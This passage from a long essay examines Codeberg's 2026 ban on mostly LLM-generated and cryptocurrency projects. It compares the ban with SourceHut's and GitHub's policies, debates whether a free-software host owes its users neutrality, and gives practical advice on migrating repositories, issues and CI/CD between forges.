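The ban was broad, but developers who believed their project avoided these problems could ask SourceHut's support staff for permission to host it, or appeal if SourceHut removed it. Those who had to leave had two months, until January 1, 2023. DeVault explained how to export their data and suggested Codeberg as one place to move it.

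He also settled whether projects could seek donations in cryptocurrency, which Codeberg's clause leaves open. SourceHut strongly discouraged this but didn't ban projects for it. Suppose Mara adds a Bitcoin address for donations to the page of her photo renamer. She would have known that the program could stay on SourceHut, but on Codeberg she has to trust the narrow reading or argue that one line on a page doesn't make a photo program "cryptocurrency related".

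Codeberg adopted SourceHut's main reason but not these provisions. Codeberg is more lenient than SourceHut as long as the presidium keeps to the narrow reading, because a harmless wallet needs no permission. Its rule will be harsher if a later presidium adopts the broad reading, since it states no exceptions, appeals or deadline. The drachma's developer could have made the same defense to SourceHut's support staff and asked for a decision.

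A host can also ban dishonest conduct without banning cryptocurrency projects. GitHub prohibits unsolicited promotion of get-rich-quick schemes and activity done for rewards such as cryptocurrency airdrops (free handouts of tokens), but Bitcoin's developers have long kept their code there. Rules like GitHub's don't protect buyers from a dishonest coin promoted elsewhere, but the host doesn't have to define "cryptocurrency-related".

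マリウス suggested that Codeberg instead require developers to declare cryptocurrency and LLM-generated projects, show a disclaimer on each, and move them to separate servers with their own quotas and perhaps fees. The disclaimer could state that Codeberg disapproves, which would address the worry about reputation quite well, though a buyer who ignored it could still lose money. Separate servers make less sense for cryptocurrency projects, because the case for banning them wasn't based on server load. DeVault mentions accounts that abused SourceHut for cryptocurrency mining, in which people earn coins by making computers do calculations, but a host can stop that by closing the accounts, as SourceHut did, without banning wallets.

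### How the two Codeberg rules differ

Unlike the AI-code rule, which depends on how a program was written, the cryptocurrency clause depends on what the program is for. Mara could make a mostly generated photo renamer comply by rewriting enough of it by hand. On the broad reading of the cryptocurrency clause, the developer of a wallet couldn't make it comply by rewriting it, because handling cryptocurrency is its purpose.

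A project's subject matter is also much easier to check than how its code was written. A moderator can usually tell from the first page of a repository that it contains a wallet, but even if moderators agree on the standard for generated code, no reliable test shows that an LLM wrote 60 percent of it. The cryptocurrency ban, at least on the narrow reading, is hard to apply because it requires judgment. Two moderators could agree on everything a wallet does and still disagree about whether hosting it harms Codeberg's reputation.

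Codeberg's informal guidelines blur the distinction a little, because they list projects tied to LLMs among those that might no longer be welcome. SourceHut explicitly combined the two tests in August 2026, when it prohibited original content "written with or which facilitates the use of" LLMs. A handwritten program that connects a text editor to an LLM breaks SourceHut's rule but not Codeberg's AI-code clause.

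Developers have less guidance on the cryptocurrency ban than on the AI-code rule, which has informal guidelines. For cryptocurrency they have defnull's comment. defnull predicted that there will be no purge, because banning a project takes far more work than leaving it alone and moderators only want to remove the worst offenders. defnull added that nobody has a right to get a project removed, so moderators can dismiss malicious complaints. That should protect most wallets from people who dislike cryptocurrency. But if a moderator decides that a wallet is bad for Codeberg's reputation, its developer has no published standard to cite.

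## Should a host of free software be neutral about what it hosts?

Armin Ronacher wrote on July 24, the day after the announcement, that he needs his code host to be predictable and "reasonably neutral" toward the open-source software it stores, but not necessarily democratic. A developer who can't tell whether a wallet or a generated program may stay on Codeberg lacks that predictability. Ronacher argues that a democratic host without a clear constitution can be less predictable and less neutral than a corporation, because a majority can always decide that some projects and people no longer belong.

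Ronacher accepts that Codeberg was within its rights. He objects as someone who wants GitHub to have competitors, preferably associations, and who thinks LLMs can help free software take power away from large companies if people use them well.

A host can be predictable without being neutral. If it accepted only programs written in Haskell, it would not be neutral, but every developer would know whether their project was allowed. Codeberg's bylaws commit it to free software in general, but they don't protect any particular free project from a simple majority that changes the Terms of Use.

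A promise to existing projects would protect them better. SourceHut ruled out retroactive enforcement of its own ban in *ToS changes and LLMs* (2026). Projects that already contain AI-assisted code may stay if they stop adding more, and SourceHut will act against users who harass people over past AI use. SourceHut's staff decided this without a user vote, which fits Ronacher's view that voting doesn't make a host predictable. But the new terms took effect for new projects after only two weeks' notice, so a developer planning years ahead could not have relied on SourceHut either.

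### Whether refusing a project is censorship

マリウス objects more strongly. They write all their code by hand, yet they consider it close to censorship for a free-software host to tell its users which kinds of software are good. They argue that once a host can remove a whole category, what matters is whether a project fits the host's position, not whether its code is legal, works or is useful to anyone. They also expect each ban to become a precedent for another.

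They reject the idea that a project needs a community to be worth hosting. In their view, a personal project needs a working build, ideally a license, and maybe a short description. They find it especially odd for Codeberg to lecture about community, because its software, Forgejo, took over contributors that Gitea had spent about six years attracting. They also cite Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, who regards LLMs as useful tools if developers use them carefully and hold the output to the usual standard.

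*Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating* reports a similar complaint from Theo Browne, who says that Codeberg now restricts what he may publish more than Apple's App Store does. He concludes that Codeberg has become a host of freely available software instead of a free-software organization.

"Censorship" is too strong a word for Codeberg's ban. A government censor can stop a work from appearing anywhere in the country, but if Codeberg removes Mara's photo renamer, she can put the same files on GitHub that afternoon. The App Store comparison has the same weakness. Apple controls the main way to get apps onto an iPhone and reviews them before release, while Codeberg doesn't control access to any device or review projects in advance. Browne has a point only in that Codeberg now restricts how developers write their code.

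The worry that one ban will set a precedent for others has more support. Another host, SourceHut, banned cryptocurrency projects in 2022 and then LLM-assisted work in 2026.

SourceHut also explained why it doesn't base hosting rules on all its views. It has firm views on Palestine, for example, but says it lacks the knowledge to turn them into rules wisely and would only cause controversy. It acts on AI because it considers itself an expert on software development and open source. This limits what it might ban, but only loosely, since a code host could claim the same expertise about advertising trackers or software for weapons. Codeberg's announcement sets no limit at all, so a developer of some other unpopular kind of software has reason to wonder whether the next assembly will ban it.

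### Software freedom and a right to hosting

Some of the anger rests on the idea that free software deserves a place on a free-software host. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* distinguishes a claim, which puts a duty on somebody else, from a liberty, which only means that a person has no duty to refrain. A free license gives Tomás the liberty to copy, change and share Mara's program, but it doesn't oblige anyone to store his copy. If it did, GitHub and SourceHut would have the same duty, and there would be no obvious reason to exempt Mara from storing it on her own laptop.

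A better version of the argument appeals to the spirit of free licenses. The Free Software Foundation's definition requires that people be allowed to run a program for any purpose, so a license that forbade cryptocurrency trading would not be free, and Codeberg would reject it. Codeberg therefore asks developers to tolerate uses of their code that they may detest, even though its own members won't host some developers' code. This attitude is somewhat inconsistent but not contradictory, because the license covers what strangers do with their copies on their own machines, while the Terms of Use cover what Codeberg stores on its servers.

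The GNU project and the Free Software Foundation developed the free-software movement's written standard for hosts. LibrePlanet's *Repository Ethics*, a page on a wiki for free-software supporters, lists the standard's main concerns as privacy, working without proprietary JavaScript, compatibility with copyleft, and not rejecting any users. GNU gave SourceForge, an older host, an F partly because it turned away people from certain countries. Before the vote, Codeberg had passing marks for both "No discrimination" and "Non-odious TOS" on a LibrePlanet checklist.

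Codeberg would probably still pass the first of these, because the rule rejects a project without rejecting its developer. Jonas could lose the repository for his weather software but keep his account. The second is more open to argument, because people can disagree about whether this sort of clause is "odious".

A right to hosting could also come from a promise. Defenders of the vote say Codeberg never promised to host everything. Codeberg did tell users it had no wish to become a "general-purpose code forge", but it was explaining why it won't take money to host proprietary or private content. Codeberg spoke more generously to free projects. Its page on Liberapay, a donation site, opens with "Keep Open-Source open for everyone!" and describes giving open-source code "a safe and friendly home". In 2021, Codeberg described its purpose as infrastructure for creating, collecting, disseminating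 and archiving free software, and mentioned no exception based on how the software was written.

A fundraising slogan is not a contract, and any host may change its terms. Still, a donor like Browne could reasonably have read the slogan as including his projects. That expectation justifies fair warning and time to move, but not permanent hosting at other people's expense.

### The members' freedom to choose a purpose

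Much of the case for the vote depends on freedom of association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Stuart Mill, who held that adults may unite "for any purpose not involving harm to others". Codeberg's members joined together to support free software, and a majority of those who voted decided that mostly AI-generated projects don't serve that purpose. If Codeberg had a duty to be neutral, the 358 people who voted for the rule would have to either help pay to store work they think damages free software or leave their own association.

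In a discussion on the social network of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free-software projects, one participant defended projects that turn away contributors who use LLMs, complaining that these communities care about free speech and copyright but forget freedom of association. Those projects are easier to defend than Codeberg's ban. Mara has to read what Tomás sends and work with him afterward, so she has a strong interest in choosing her collaborators. Codeberg's members can host Jonas's program without ever dealing with him.

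Two questions in the encyclopedia's article point to the limits of the defense. One is how far members may reshape an association. Codeberg's members didn't rewrite its purpose, and their reading of it is at least plausible, because Codeberg presents the rule as a way to keep human collaboration at its center. The other is how much control members should have over decisions that harm outsiders. Most Codeberg users are outsiders, since they rely on the site without belonging to the association. The harm to them is mainly the work and disruption of moving, which Codeberg can reduce by giving them time. This harm doesn't outweigh the members' freedom to choose, but it is a reason to use that freedom carefully.

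SourceHut goes further, saying that every organization has politics and that it prefers to be open about its own. It wants to offer people who share its concerns about AI a safe place to work and find each other. Someone who avoids AI for ethical reasons may value such a place a great deal, and a host that accepts everything can't provide it.

Holwerda (2026), in *Codeberg’s programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects*, defends the vote by arguing that programming is a form of artistic expression, no different from writing, painting or composing, so it is natural for programmers to oppose AI as other artists do. This could explain why a host may choose what it hosts, just as a gallery may show only hand-drawn comics without wronging the people who generate theirs. But a gallery looks at each picture before hanging it, whereas Codeberg stores hundreds of thousands of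 repositories that its volunteers have never read. Many programs also aren't very expressive. The owner of a script that converts bank statements probably cares only that the totals are right. And if code is art, removing it because of how its author made it looks more like censorship than removing a tool would.

Holwerda also cites polls in which 70 to 80 percent of people oppose AI. Alfman, a reader, replied that most people like assistants that help them with tasks but dislike spam and data centers near their homes, so a single figure doesn't show what they object to. Popularity is a weak argument here anyway. Members may follow their own majority because the association is theirs, and they would be equally free to do so if the public supported AI. Critics who ask for neutrality want protection for unpopular projects, so showing that a project is unpopular doesn't rebut them.

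### Small hosts and dominant ones

The programming streamer ThePrimeagen thinks people are holding Codeberg to the wrong standard, according to *Codeberg's LLM ban*, a summary of his video. He points out that Codeberg relies on donations and fees, while a company worth trillions of dollars backs GitHub. He thinks communities can have different rules, and that people can go to Codeberg to work with others and become better engineers, and elsewhere to generate something quickly.

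He doesn't accept all of Codeberg's reasoning. He likes single-use software because he thinks most ideas are bad and a quick attempt reveals this early. He once spent about two months writing a tool by hand for the text editor Neovim before deciding the idea didn't work, and he wishes he had generated it instead. This is a good argument for making throwaway programs, but a weaker one for publishing them on a charity's servers.

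GitHub isn't neutral either. It forbids obscene, fraudulent and off-topic content, as well as some false information that could harm the public, and it keeps full discretion over enforcement. But its policies have no rule about who or what wrote the code. Developers have more reason to demand neutrality from GitHub than from Codeberg, because being shut out of GitHub harms them more.

Lalit Maganti's post *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* explains this drawback. The vote didn't surprise Maganti, who sees Codeberg as a host with a mission and says it never presented itself as neutral infrastructure. Maganti notes that its bylaws mention raising awareness of social and philosophical questions. Maganti was more interested in the disappointment of people who reacted as if one of the few plausible replacements for GitHub had ruled them out.

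Maganti thinks the reaction shows that open-source developers have many sites that can store a repository but few that can support a community around it. A stranger who finds a bug in a GitHub project usually already has an account and knows how to report it. On Maganti's own server, the same person would first have to register and learn local customs, and most wouldn't bother. GitHub also used to help people find projects through a feed of what the developers they followed had starred, but Maganti has almost never looked at that feed since GitHub redesigned it.

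Maganti therefore rejects the common reply that anyone unhappy with Codeberg can just run Forgejo. Running a forge works well for personal projects, but it doesn't bring contributors. Maganti doesn't want every project on one central site either. Separate hosts could bring contributors if they shared accounts, conventions and ways to find projects.

Maganti sees every competitor except GitLab as built around decentralization or a social mission, and wonders whether a deliberately boring company could do better. It would charge developers and small organizations directly, focus on making collaboration pleasant and reliable, and grow only as fast as its revenue allowed. The obstacle is that a shared community becomes valuable only after many people have joined. Bitbucket, an ordinary commercial host, never developed a community comparable to GitHub's.

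If Maganti is right, exclusion from Codeberg does limited damage, because most potential contributors were on GitHub anyway. A small host then owes its users less neutrality than a dominant one. But exclusion also sends developers back to GitHub, which strengthens the company that Codeberg's founders wanted people to be able to leave. Ronacher regrets this most. It is a strategic setback for anyone who wants GitHub to have rivals, and Codeberg's members may have underestimated it. Still, Codeberg isn't obliged to host everyone just because nobody else has built a better GitHub.

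The supporters' best answer is that developers need a choice of hosts more than they need each host to be neutral. One forge could refuse generated code, another could welcome it, and a third could take only games. This works if projects can move without much effort and their contributors can follow them. Maganti says this isn't easy yet.

### A strict line or a loose one

Ronacher would prefer a harsher rule to the present one. He thinks that if Codeberg wants no LLM involvement, it should say so, and if it objects only to spam and heavy resource use, it should write rules about those. He expects "the center" to leave, presumably meaning developers who neither avoid LLMs nor rely on them for everything. Judging by the tone of the discussion, he thinks the community is already much stricter than the written rule.

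Browne would take the second option. He endorses only one of the categories that Codeberg listed as perhaps unwelcome, projects whose resource use is out of proportion to the number of people involved. He says he would have supported restrictions and donated more if Codeberg had begun its announcement with the share of its build time used by generated projects that have no users. He dismisses the other categories. If people can no longer tell generated projects from expert ones, he takes that as a sign that the quality of the two is converging. It could equally mean that generated projects have only come to look better maintained.

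SourceHut chose something close to Ronacher's first option. Its ban covers any LLM help with code, artwork, bug reports or emails. The three approaches treat familiar cases very differently:

| Project | SourceHut's ban | Codeberg's AI-code rule | A rule on resources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, apart from a few suggested half-lines | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mara's renamer, 70% generated by lines | Not allowed | Depends on what moderators count | Allowed |
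| Jonas's software, with 120 builds a day | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed if he builds less |

SourceHut's rule is the clearest, but it excludes the most people, including many whom Codeberg's members would be glad to have. It is also the hardest to check, since nobody can detect a single accepted AI suggestion, so SourceHut threatens to suspend people who are found to have lied. A rule on resource use excludes the fewest people, and moderators can check it by measuring usage. But it would not satisfy members who object to generated code itself, and they may well be most of those who voted for the ban.

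Codeberg's looser wording has advantages too. Moderators can allow a harmless project that the drafters didn't anticipate, and users can't game the rule by staying just within a fixed threshold. Codeberg's existing rule on private storage is similarly loose, though it does give a figure of 100 MB.

ThePrimeagen says that without a measurement, enforcement comes down to selective judgment, and he asks what would happen to a handcrafted project that has since shifted to heavy LLM use. The current moderators may be lenient, but a developer choosing where to host a project for ten years has to guess how lenient their successors will be. Even a 2 percent chance of removal each year would amount to about 18 percent over the decade.

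Codeberg has seen lenient enforcement fail before. It tolerated blogs that its old license rule excluded, but later found that the terms had "confused or scared away users" whose aims matched its own, including authors, artists and speakers who wanted to share their slides. These users had believed the rule, so leniency helped only people who hadn't read it or who knew that Codeberg didn't strictly enforce it.

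The same thing is likely to happen with generated code. Sakkinen asked for permission before publishing Puu OS, a handmade system that the clause allows. A less careful developer would have uploaded it without asking. A vague rule with gentle enforcement thus protects people who take risks better than people who try to comply.

Codeberg could keep its rule and remove much of this uncertainty by making the informal guidelines binding, warning developers before it removes anything, and letting them appeal. Even GitHub, which has wide discretion, promises notice before it deletes a repository that strains its systems, and it has an appeals form. Appeals would take up volunteers' time, but there would probably be few of them, since there are no known removals so far.

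## Where projects can go: Codeberg, GitHub and the alternatives

A developer who leaves Codeberg over the July vote will probably think of GitHub first. In the eight months before the vote, some well-known projects left GitHub for Codeberg or at least reduced their reliance on GitHub, for reasons that are relevant to anyone moving back.

### Why projects left GitHub

The Zig programming language made its GitHub repository read-only on November 26, 2025, and moved to Codeberg. Its founder, Andrew Kelley, explained the decision in the Zig Software Foundation's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025). GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service, seemed to run jobs in random order, and Zig's developers couldn't intervene manually. Builds piled up until even changes to Zig's main branch went unchecked. More machines would have helped, but Kelley didn't want to spend donations working around GitHub's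 faults.

Techzine's *Zig project leaves GitHub due to excessive AI* describes one of those faults. A script meant to make a machine wait could instead run forever and use all of its processor time. Someone reported the fault in April 2025 and GitHub delivered a fix in August, but the report stayed open until December 1, five days after Zig's announcement. Kelley blamed Microsoft's focus on AI and recalled that GitHub's chief executive had told developers to "embrace AI or get out". The delay is good evidence of neglect but weaker evidence that AI caused it, since companies left bug reports open long before LLMs.

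Complaints about GitHub's reliability continued in 2026. In late April, Mitchell Hashimoto announced that the terminal program Ghostty would leave GitHub because of frequent outages, one of which had kept him from reviewing pull requests for about two hours that day. *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* notes that Ghostty had no obvious new host and was in talks with several providers. In July, a robotics developer complained in *GitHub & Code Hosting* that GitHub's pages sometimes wouldn't load, and considered setting up a private forge just to read other people's code.

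Gentoo, a Linux distribution, turned to Codeberg for a different reason, which heise's *Too much Copilot* quotes as "continued attempts to force Copilot usage for our repositories". It's FOSS's *Gentoo Takes the First Step to Ditch Microsoft Copilot-Infested GitHub* reports that Gentoo began accepting pull requests through Codeberg in early 2026, at first only for its collection of package recipes. Gentoo hosts its main repository itself and keeps copies on GitHub and Codeberg for contributors' convenience. During Codeberg's outage in November 2026, it therefore lost access only to a copy, while Zig lost access to its main repository.

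Guix, a package manager and Linux distribution, never relied on GitHub before moving to Codeberg. Its developers handled bug reports and code changes by email, using a server run by the GNU project. Courtès described the problems with this system in *Migrating repositories, issues, and patches to Codeberg*. Someone with a series of changes had to email a cover letter, wait for a number, and then send the rest. Bugs stayed on the list after somebody had fixed them. On May 7, 2025, Guix accepted the proposal to move, which a single objection would have stopped. Of the 49 people entitled to take part, 33 responded and none objected.

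Courtès preferred Codeberg to SourceHut because SourceHut also depends on email. He preferred it to a server run by Guix because Guix's administrators already had enough to do. More than a year before Codeberg's vote, the proposal warned that the association might one day "suffer from governance issues", and suggested that Guix could give it money or join it as a voting member.

None of these projects complained that GitHub hosted other people's generated code. Zig and Gentoo objected to how GitHub treated them, and Codeberg could have given them what they wanted without the AI-code rule. It's also unclear whether Codeberg is more reliable. When Zig announced its move, a user reported in the forum thread *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* that the new page took half a minute to load, though it soon recovered.

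### A project's ban and a host's ban

Developers can keep AI out of their own projects on almost any host. Zig banned all LLM contributions while it was still on GitHub, and heise lists Gentoo among the projects that often reject AI-generated code.

A project's ban limits what its maintainers accept from other people, while a host's ban limits what owners can publish in their own projects. Tomás loses an afternoon's work if he sends a generated change to a project that forbids it, but Mara has to move her whole photo renamer to another host if Codeberg's moderators decide it is mostly generated. Maintainers can also make an exception on the spot, and their rule usually covers only one program, so a contributor who dislikes it can work on another.

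When a project and its host both have rules on generated code, the stricter one applies. Zig bans even a single generated line, which Codeberg would allow. A project that welcomes generated changes can accept them on Codeberg until they make up most of its code, but it can't accept any on SourceHut.

Still, a host can make a project's own ban easier or harder to enforce. Kelley thought that some people broke Zig's ban because GitHub kept urging them to write bug reports with Copilot, and hoped to see fewer violations on Codeberg. That is plausible, but Kelley gave no counts, and anyone can paste a chatbot's text into a form on either site. If violations did fall, part of the reason might be that fewer strangers have a Codeberg account.

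### Departures and arrivals since the vote

The makers of the Helium browser removed their mirrors from Codeberg in August, a decision Sudhanshu K linked to both the cryptocurrency ban and the limits on generated code. Because these were only mirrors, Helium had no bug tracker or builds to move. Leaving would have been much harder for a project that did its daily work on Codeberg, so Helium's departure is weak evidence of how many such projects want to leave.

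On August 27, SourceHut announced its stricter ban on AI-assisted work, which took effect for new projects on September 10. The exception for copies of outside code is fairly generous. A team that maintains one part of the Linux kernel may do its own work on SourceHut if the team's AI policy matches SourceHut's, but the kernel project as a whole could not, because its policy is too lenient about LLMs.

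SourceHut also promises to consider other exceptions case by case. Existing projects that want to continue using AI must leave as soon as they reasonably can, but there is no fixed deadline, and SourceHut offers to help them plan the move. It suggests Forgejo, GitHub or a separate server running SourceHut's software. Codeberg was less specific, telling affected projects only that "other places" might suit them better.

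SourceHut's ban also rules out an obvious alternative. A developer who leaves Codeberg because an LLM wrote most of a program would break SourceHut's rule by moving the program there.

Other projects moved to Codeberg after the vote. GHCup, which installs the tools for the Haskell language, moved to the shared space described in *Haskell on Codeberg*. *MovingPandas is moving to Codeberg* (Graser, 2026) announced on September 14 that a Python library for analyzing movement data would follow a sister project there. Graser had been testing Codeberg for more than a year and had seen GitHub's performance decline. In November, Yorick Peterse, the creator of the programming language Inko, published an account of moving from GitHub to Codeberg.

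Ronacher had predicted that "the center" would leave, but these moves don't show whether it did. Developers tend to announce where they are going, but few post about deleting a side project. The people who arrived mostly wanted to get away from GitHub, so they may have come despite disliking the AI-code rule.

Codeberg's growth figures don't measure the vote's effect either, because they predate it. Membership doubled between January 2025 and Zig's move, according to daily.dev's *Zig quits GitHub, gripes about Microsoft's AI obsession*, and rose by about another 40 percent by June 2026. Even a newer figure would be hard to interpret, because it would include people who joined to oppose the rule, as Theo Browne decided to do. The number of active repositories would be a better measure.

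### The hosts compared

The main hosts differ on training AI with users' code. GitHub reserves the right to train models on its users' data, as heise points out, while Codeberg's members voted never to do so. DeVault (2025) wrote that SourceHut would not supply its data in bulk to companies that want to feed it to an LLM, even for money. SourceHut can afford to refuse because its income comes from subscriptions.

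| Option | Rule on AI | License limits | Cost | CI/CD | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeberg | No mostly generated projects | Public work needs a free license | Free | Shared machines; access to Woodpecker on request | Vague rules on AI and cryptocurrency |
| SourceHut | No AI-assisted original work or generative AI software | Meant for free software | Users choose what they pay; free in hardship | Included | Email workflow that puts off newcomers |
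| GitHub | None on who wrote the code | Any license | Free for public projects; paid plans | GitHub Actions | Outages, and dependence on Microsoft |
| GitLab | No general ban | Any license | Free plan; paid plans | Included | Fewer people come across the project |
| Other public Forgejo servers | Operator decides | Operator decides | Usually free | Varies | Operator may give up |
| Own Forgejo server | Owner decides | Owner decides | A server and the owner's time | Owner's machines | Upkeep, crawlers, few contributors |
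| Peer-to-peer or federated forges | No central rule | No central rule | Usually free | Patchy | Unfinished software |

Inko, a small programming language, is an example of the risk at GitLab. It left GitHub for GitLab in 2018 because GitLab then had better tools, especially for CI/CD. Its developers expected fewer contributions at first but hoped that GitLab would become more popular. It didn't, and Inko returned to GitHub when finding contributors became one of its goals for 2023. One project is weak evidence, but Inko's experience fits Maganti's view that good software alone doesn't bring people to a forge.

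Peer-to-peer forges try to work without a host. With Radicle, participants' computers keep copies of a repository, including its bug reports and proposed changes, and pass updates to each other. No moderator can remove a project from everybody's computer. But Maganti points out that visitors can only read a Radicle project in their browser. They have to install Radicle to report a bug, and few people will do that just to report a crash in a photo program. Radicle also has no releases or package registry. Maganti finds Tangled more promising because its home page helps visitors discover projects, as GitHub's once did, but it is still an early test version.

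In the discussion that TheBlueMatt opened about moving Bitcoin's development off GitHub, a participant proposed Nostr, a protocol for publishing signed messages through many independent servers. A maintainer would sign an announcement listing the Git servers that host the code. If one server removed the project, people would fetch it from the next one on the list. That would protect well against a hosting ban, but somebody would still have to run those servers. Another participant answered that nothing had ever stopped Bitcoin's developers from working on any platform they liked.

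Federation would keep separate servers but connect them, much as email lets people on different services write to each other. Tomás could report a bug on Mara's server with his Codeberg account. Forgejo's developers have been working on this for a long time and still call it experimental. They haven't yet built the moderation tools, and without those, maintainers who already get too many generated pull requests would hardly want to accept more from every server on the internet.

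### What moves with the code

Most published accounts describe moves from GitHub to Forgejo. Projects that leave Codeberg because of the new rules go through the same steps, but the steps rank differently in difficulty. These projects can move most easily to another Forgejo server.

To move the code, Mara can copy her whole repository with "git clone --mirror" and send it to an empty one elsewhere with "git push --mirror". This transfers every commit with its author and date, all the branches (parallel versions) and the tags that mark releases. If she stored very large files with Git's add-on for them, those may need a separate command. Even if Codeberg removed the project, she could restore the code from her laptop.

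Git history doesn't include bug reports, pull requests or release files, so Mara needs an importer for those. On Codeberg or any other Forgejo server, she would click the "+" button, choose "New migration", and enter the project's old address. rOpenSci's *Code Hosting Options Beyond GitHub* (2025) says that Codeberg and GitLab can both copy issues, labels, pull requests and releases from GitHub and leave the original intact. The importer creates the new repository, so Mara should use it before she pushes anything by hand. *Moving from GitHub to Codeberg, for lazy people* calls the import the easiest part of a move. Developers have also written separate tools, such as one by dusoft (2026) that imports projects from GitHub and GitLab into Forgejo.

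An importer reads from the old site, so it can't copy a project that site has already removed. A developer on Codeberg's list of possibly unwelcome projects doesn't have to leave yet, but would be wise to import a copy elsewhere now. Courtès considers a move between two Forgejo servers fairly simple, because Forgejo can import the issues, pull requests and settings of another Forgejo project. For other destinations, a program can download the raw data from Forgejo, but somebody would have to write a script to turn it into issues on the new site.

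Some projects do not import their issues. Zig left its old ones open on GitHub and began numbering at 30000 on Codeberg. Developers refer to bugs by number, so starting again at 1 would have made a reference like "#214" ambiguous. Zig's maintainers still look at the old pull requests, and asked people to move one only if they needed to change or discuss it. Guix decided that turning email threads into issues would lose too much for too little benefit. It accepted reports both by email and on Codeberg for several months, until the end of 2025.

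### What breaks

Old links keep working as long as the old repository stays up in a read-only state. Marijn Haverbeke, who develops the text editor components CodeMirror and ProseMirror, planned for this when moving both from GitHub to a private Forgejo server. *CodeMirror's migration to Forgejo* explains that GitHub links will still open but that nobody can comment there anymore. The import keeps the issue numbers, so readers can find the same discussion on the new server. *ProseMirror's Migration to Forgejo* describes the same plan. A project that Codeberg forces out may not be allowed to leave an archive behind, in which case all links to its old repository from other websites would break.

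Links inside the project can break too. rOpenSci warns that GitHub's automatic links between issues may get lost. Forgejo also used to break links between documents, such as "/docs/install.md", by looking for them at the top of the whole site instead of the top of the project. Forgejo (2026) changed this in version 17.0, released on October 15, to make moves from other forges easier.

When a project moves, everyone with a copy of the repository must also tell Git the new address. Guix's developers considered avoiding this by using their own address, git.guix.gnu.org, which would redirect to whichever host they were using. Small projects can do the same with any domain they control. If they have a current copy elsewhere, they can then switch hosts without asking anyone to change a setting, which would have been useful during Codeberg's outage in November.

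CI/CD is much harder to predict. Forgejo imitates GitHub Actions and reads the same instruction files. Those files usually combine ready-made steps, also called actions, for common jobs such as downloading the code or publishing a release. *Which of your GitHub Actions survive a move to Codeberg* (Iain, 2026) tested the 30 most common actions on the Linux system that Codeberg's build machines use. Eleven worked unchanged, seven worked after a small correction, and the other twelve needed something else.

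The small correction is to replace short names with full GitHub addresses. On GitHub, a short name such as "actions/checkout" refers to a repository there. Forgejo looks for the same name in a collection that its administrators maintain by hand, and 12 of the 30 weren't in it. Writing out the full address fixed seven of those. Steps that save files from a build failed because they don't run on most servers other than GitHub's, but Forgejo has its own versions that work. Steps that build container images (packages of a program with everything it needs to run) failed because Codeberg's machines lack a background program that these steps need. Forgejo has no direct equivalent of GitHub's website hosting, but Codeberg has a separate service for websites.

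Suppose Mara's builds download the code, install Python, save the finished program and publish a release. Going by Iain's results, she would have to change two lines, the one that saves the program and the one that publishes it. A project that builds container images would have to build them on other machines. Iain also found a step that reported success although it had done nothing, so Mara should check that her release contains the files. She will also have to re-enter any passwords and keys her builds use, because importers don't copy them. A project moving from Codeberg's Woodpecker service to GitHub would have to rewrite its build instructions, since the formats differ.

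Contributors' accounts don't move either. Tomás needs an account on the new site and has to subscribe again to the discussions he was following. Haverbeke made this easier by letting people log in with their GitHub or Codeberg account. Projects also need to think about permissions. At Guix, people with access to one repository had been able to change all of them, and Courtès used the move to give each repository its own list of people with access.

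A project can also lose income. Much of the Zig foundation's revenue came through GitHub Sponsors, a donation service, and Kelley had to ask donors to switch to Every.org. Forgejo 17.0 can show a "Donate" button that lists a project's donation pages, but donors who give monthly through GitHub must still set up a new payment.

### Which host suits which project

Codeberg is still a good choice for an established program with volunteers and mostly handwritten code. The AI-code rule is unlikely to affect it, and the members' pledge on training may matter to its contributors. The library catalog that is 75 percent generated could probably stay too, but only the informal guidelines protect it, so its maintainers should keep a current copy on a second host. Git can push each change to both hosts.

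SourceHut is the only one of these hosts whose rules fully suit developers who want nothing to do with AI, but they and any newcomers have to be comfortable working by email. A project that wants pull requests in the browser can use Codeberg and adopt its own AI ban, as Zig did.

Jonas, with his generated weather software and 120 builds a day, would have the least trouble on GitHub. If he dislikes Microsoft or the outages, his own Forgejo server would also work well. He has only fifteen users, so he would lose few contributors. He could run the builds on his own computer, but he would have to deal with crawlers himself.

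For a cryptocurrency wallet, or any other program that a host might suddenly object to, being able to survive removal matters more than finding the perfect host. A team that can maintain its own Forgejo server can follow the example of rust-bitcoin and LDK. A single developer could use GitHub or a public Forgejo server whose operator accepts such software, keep a second copy of the code and issues elsewhere, and give users an address on the developer's own domain that can point to either copy.
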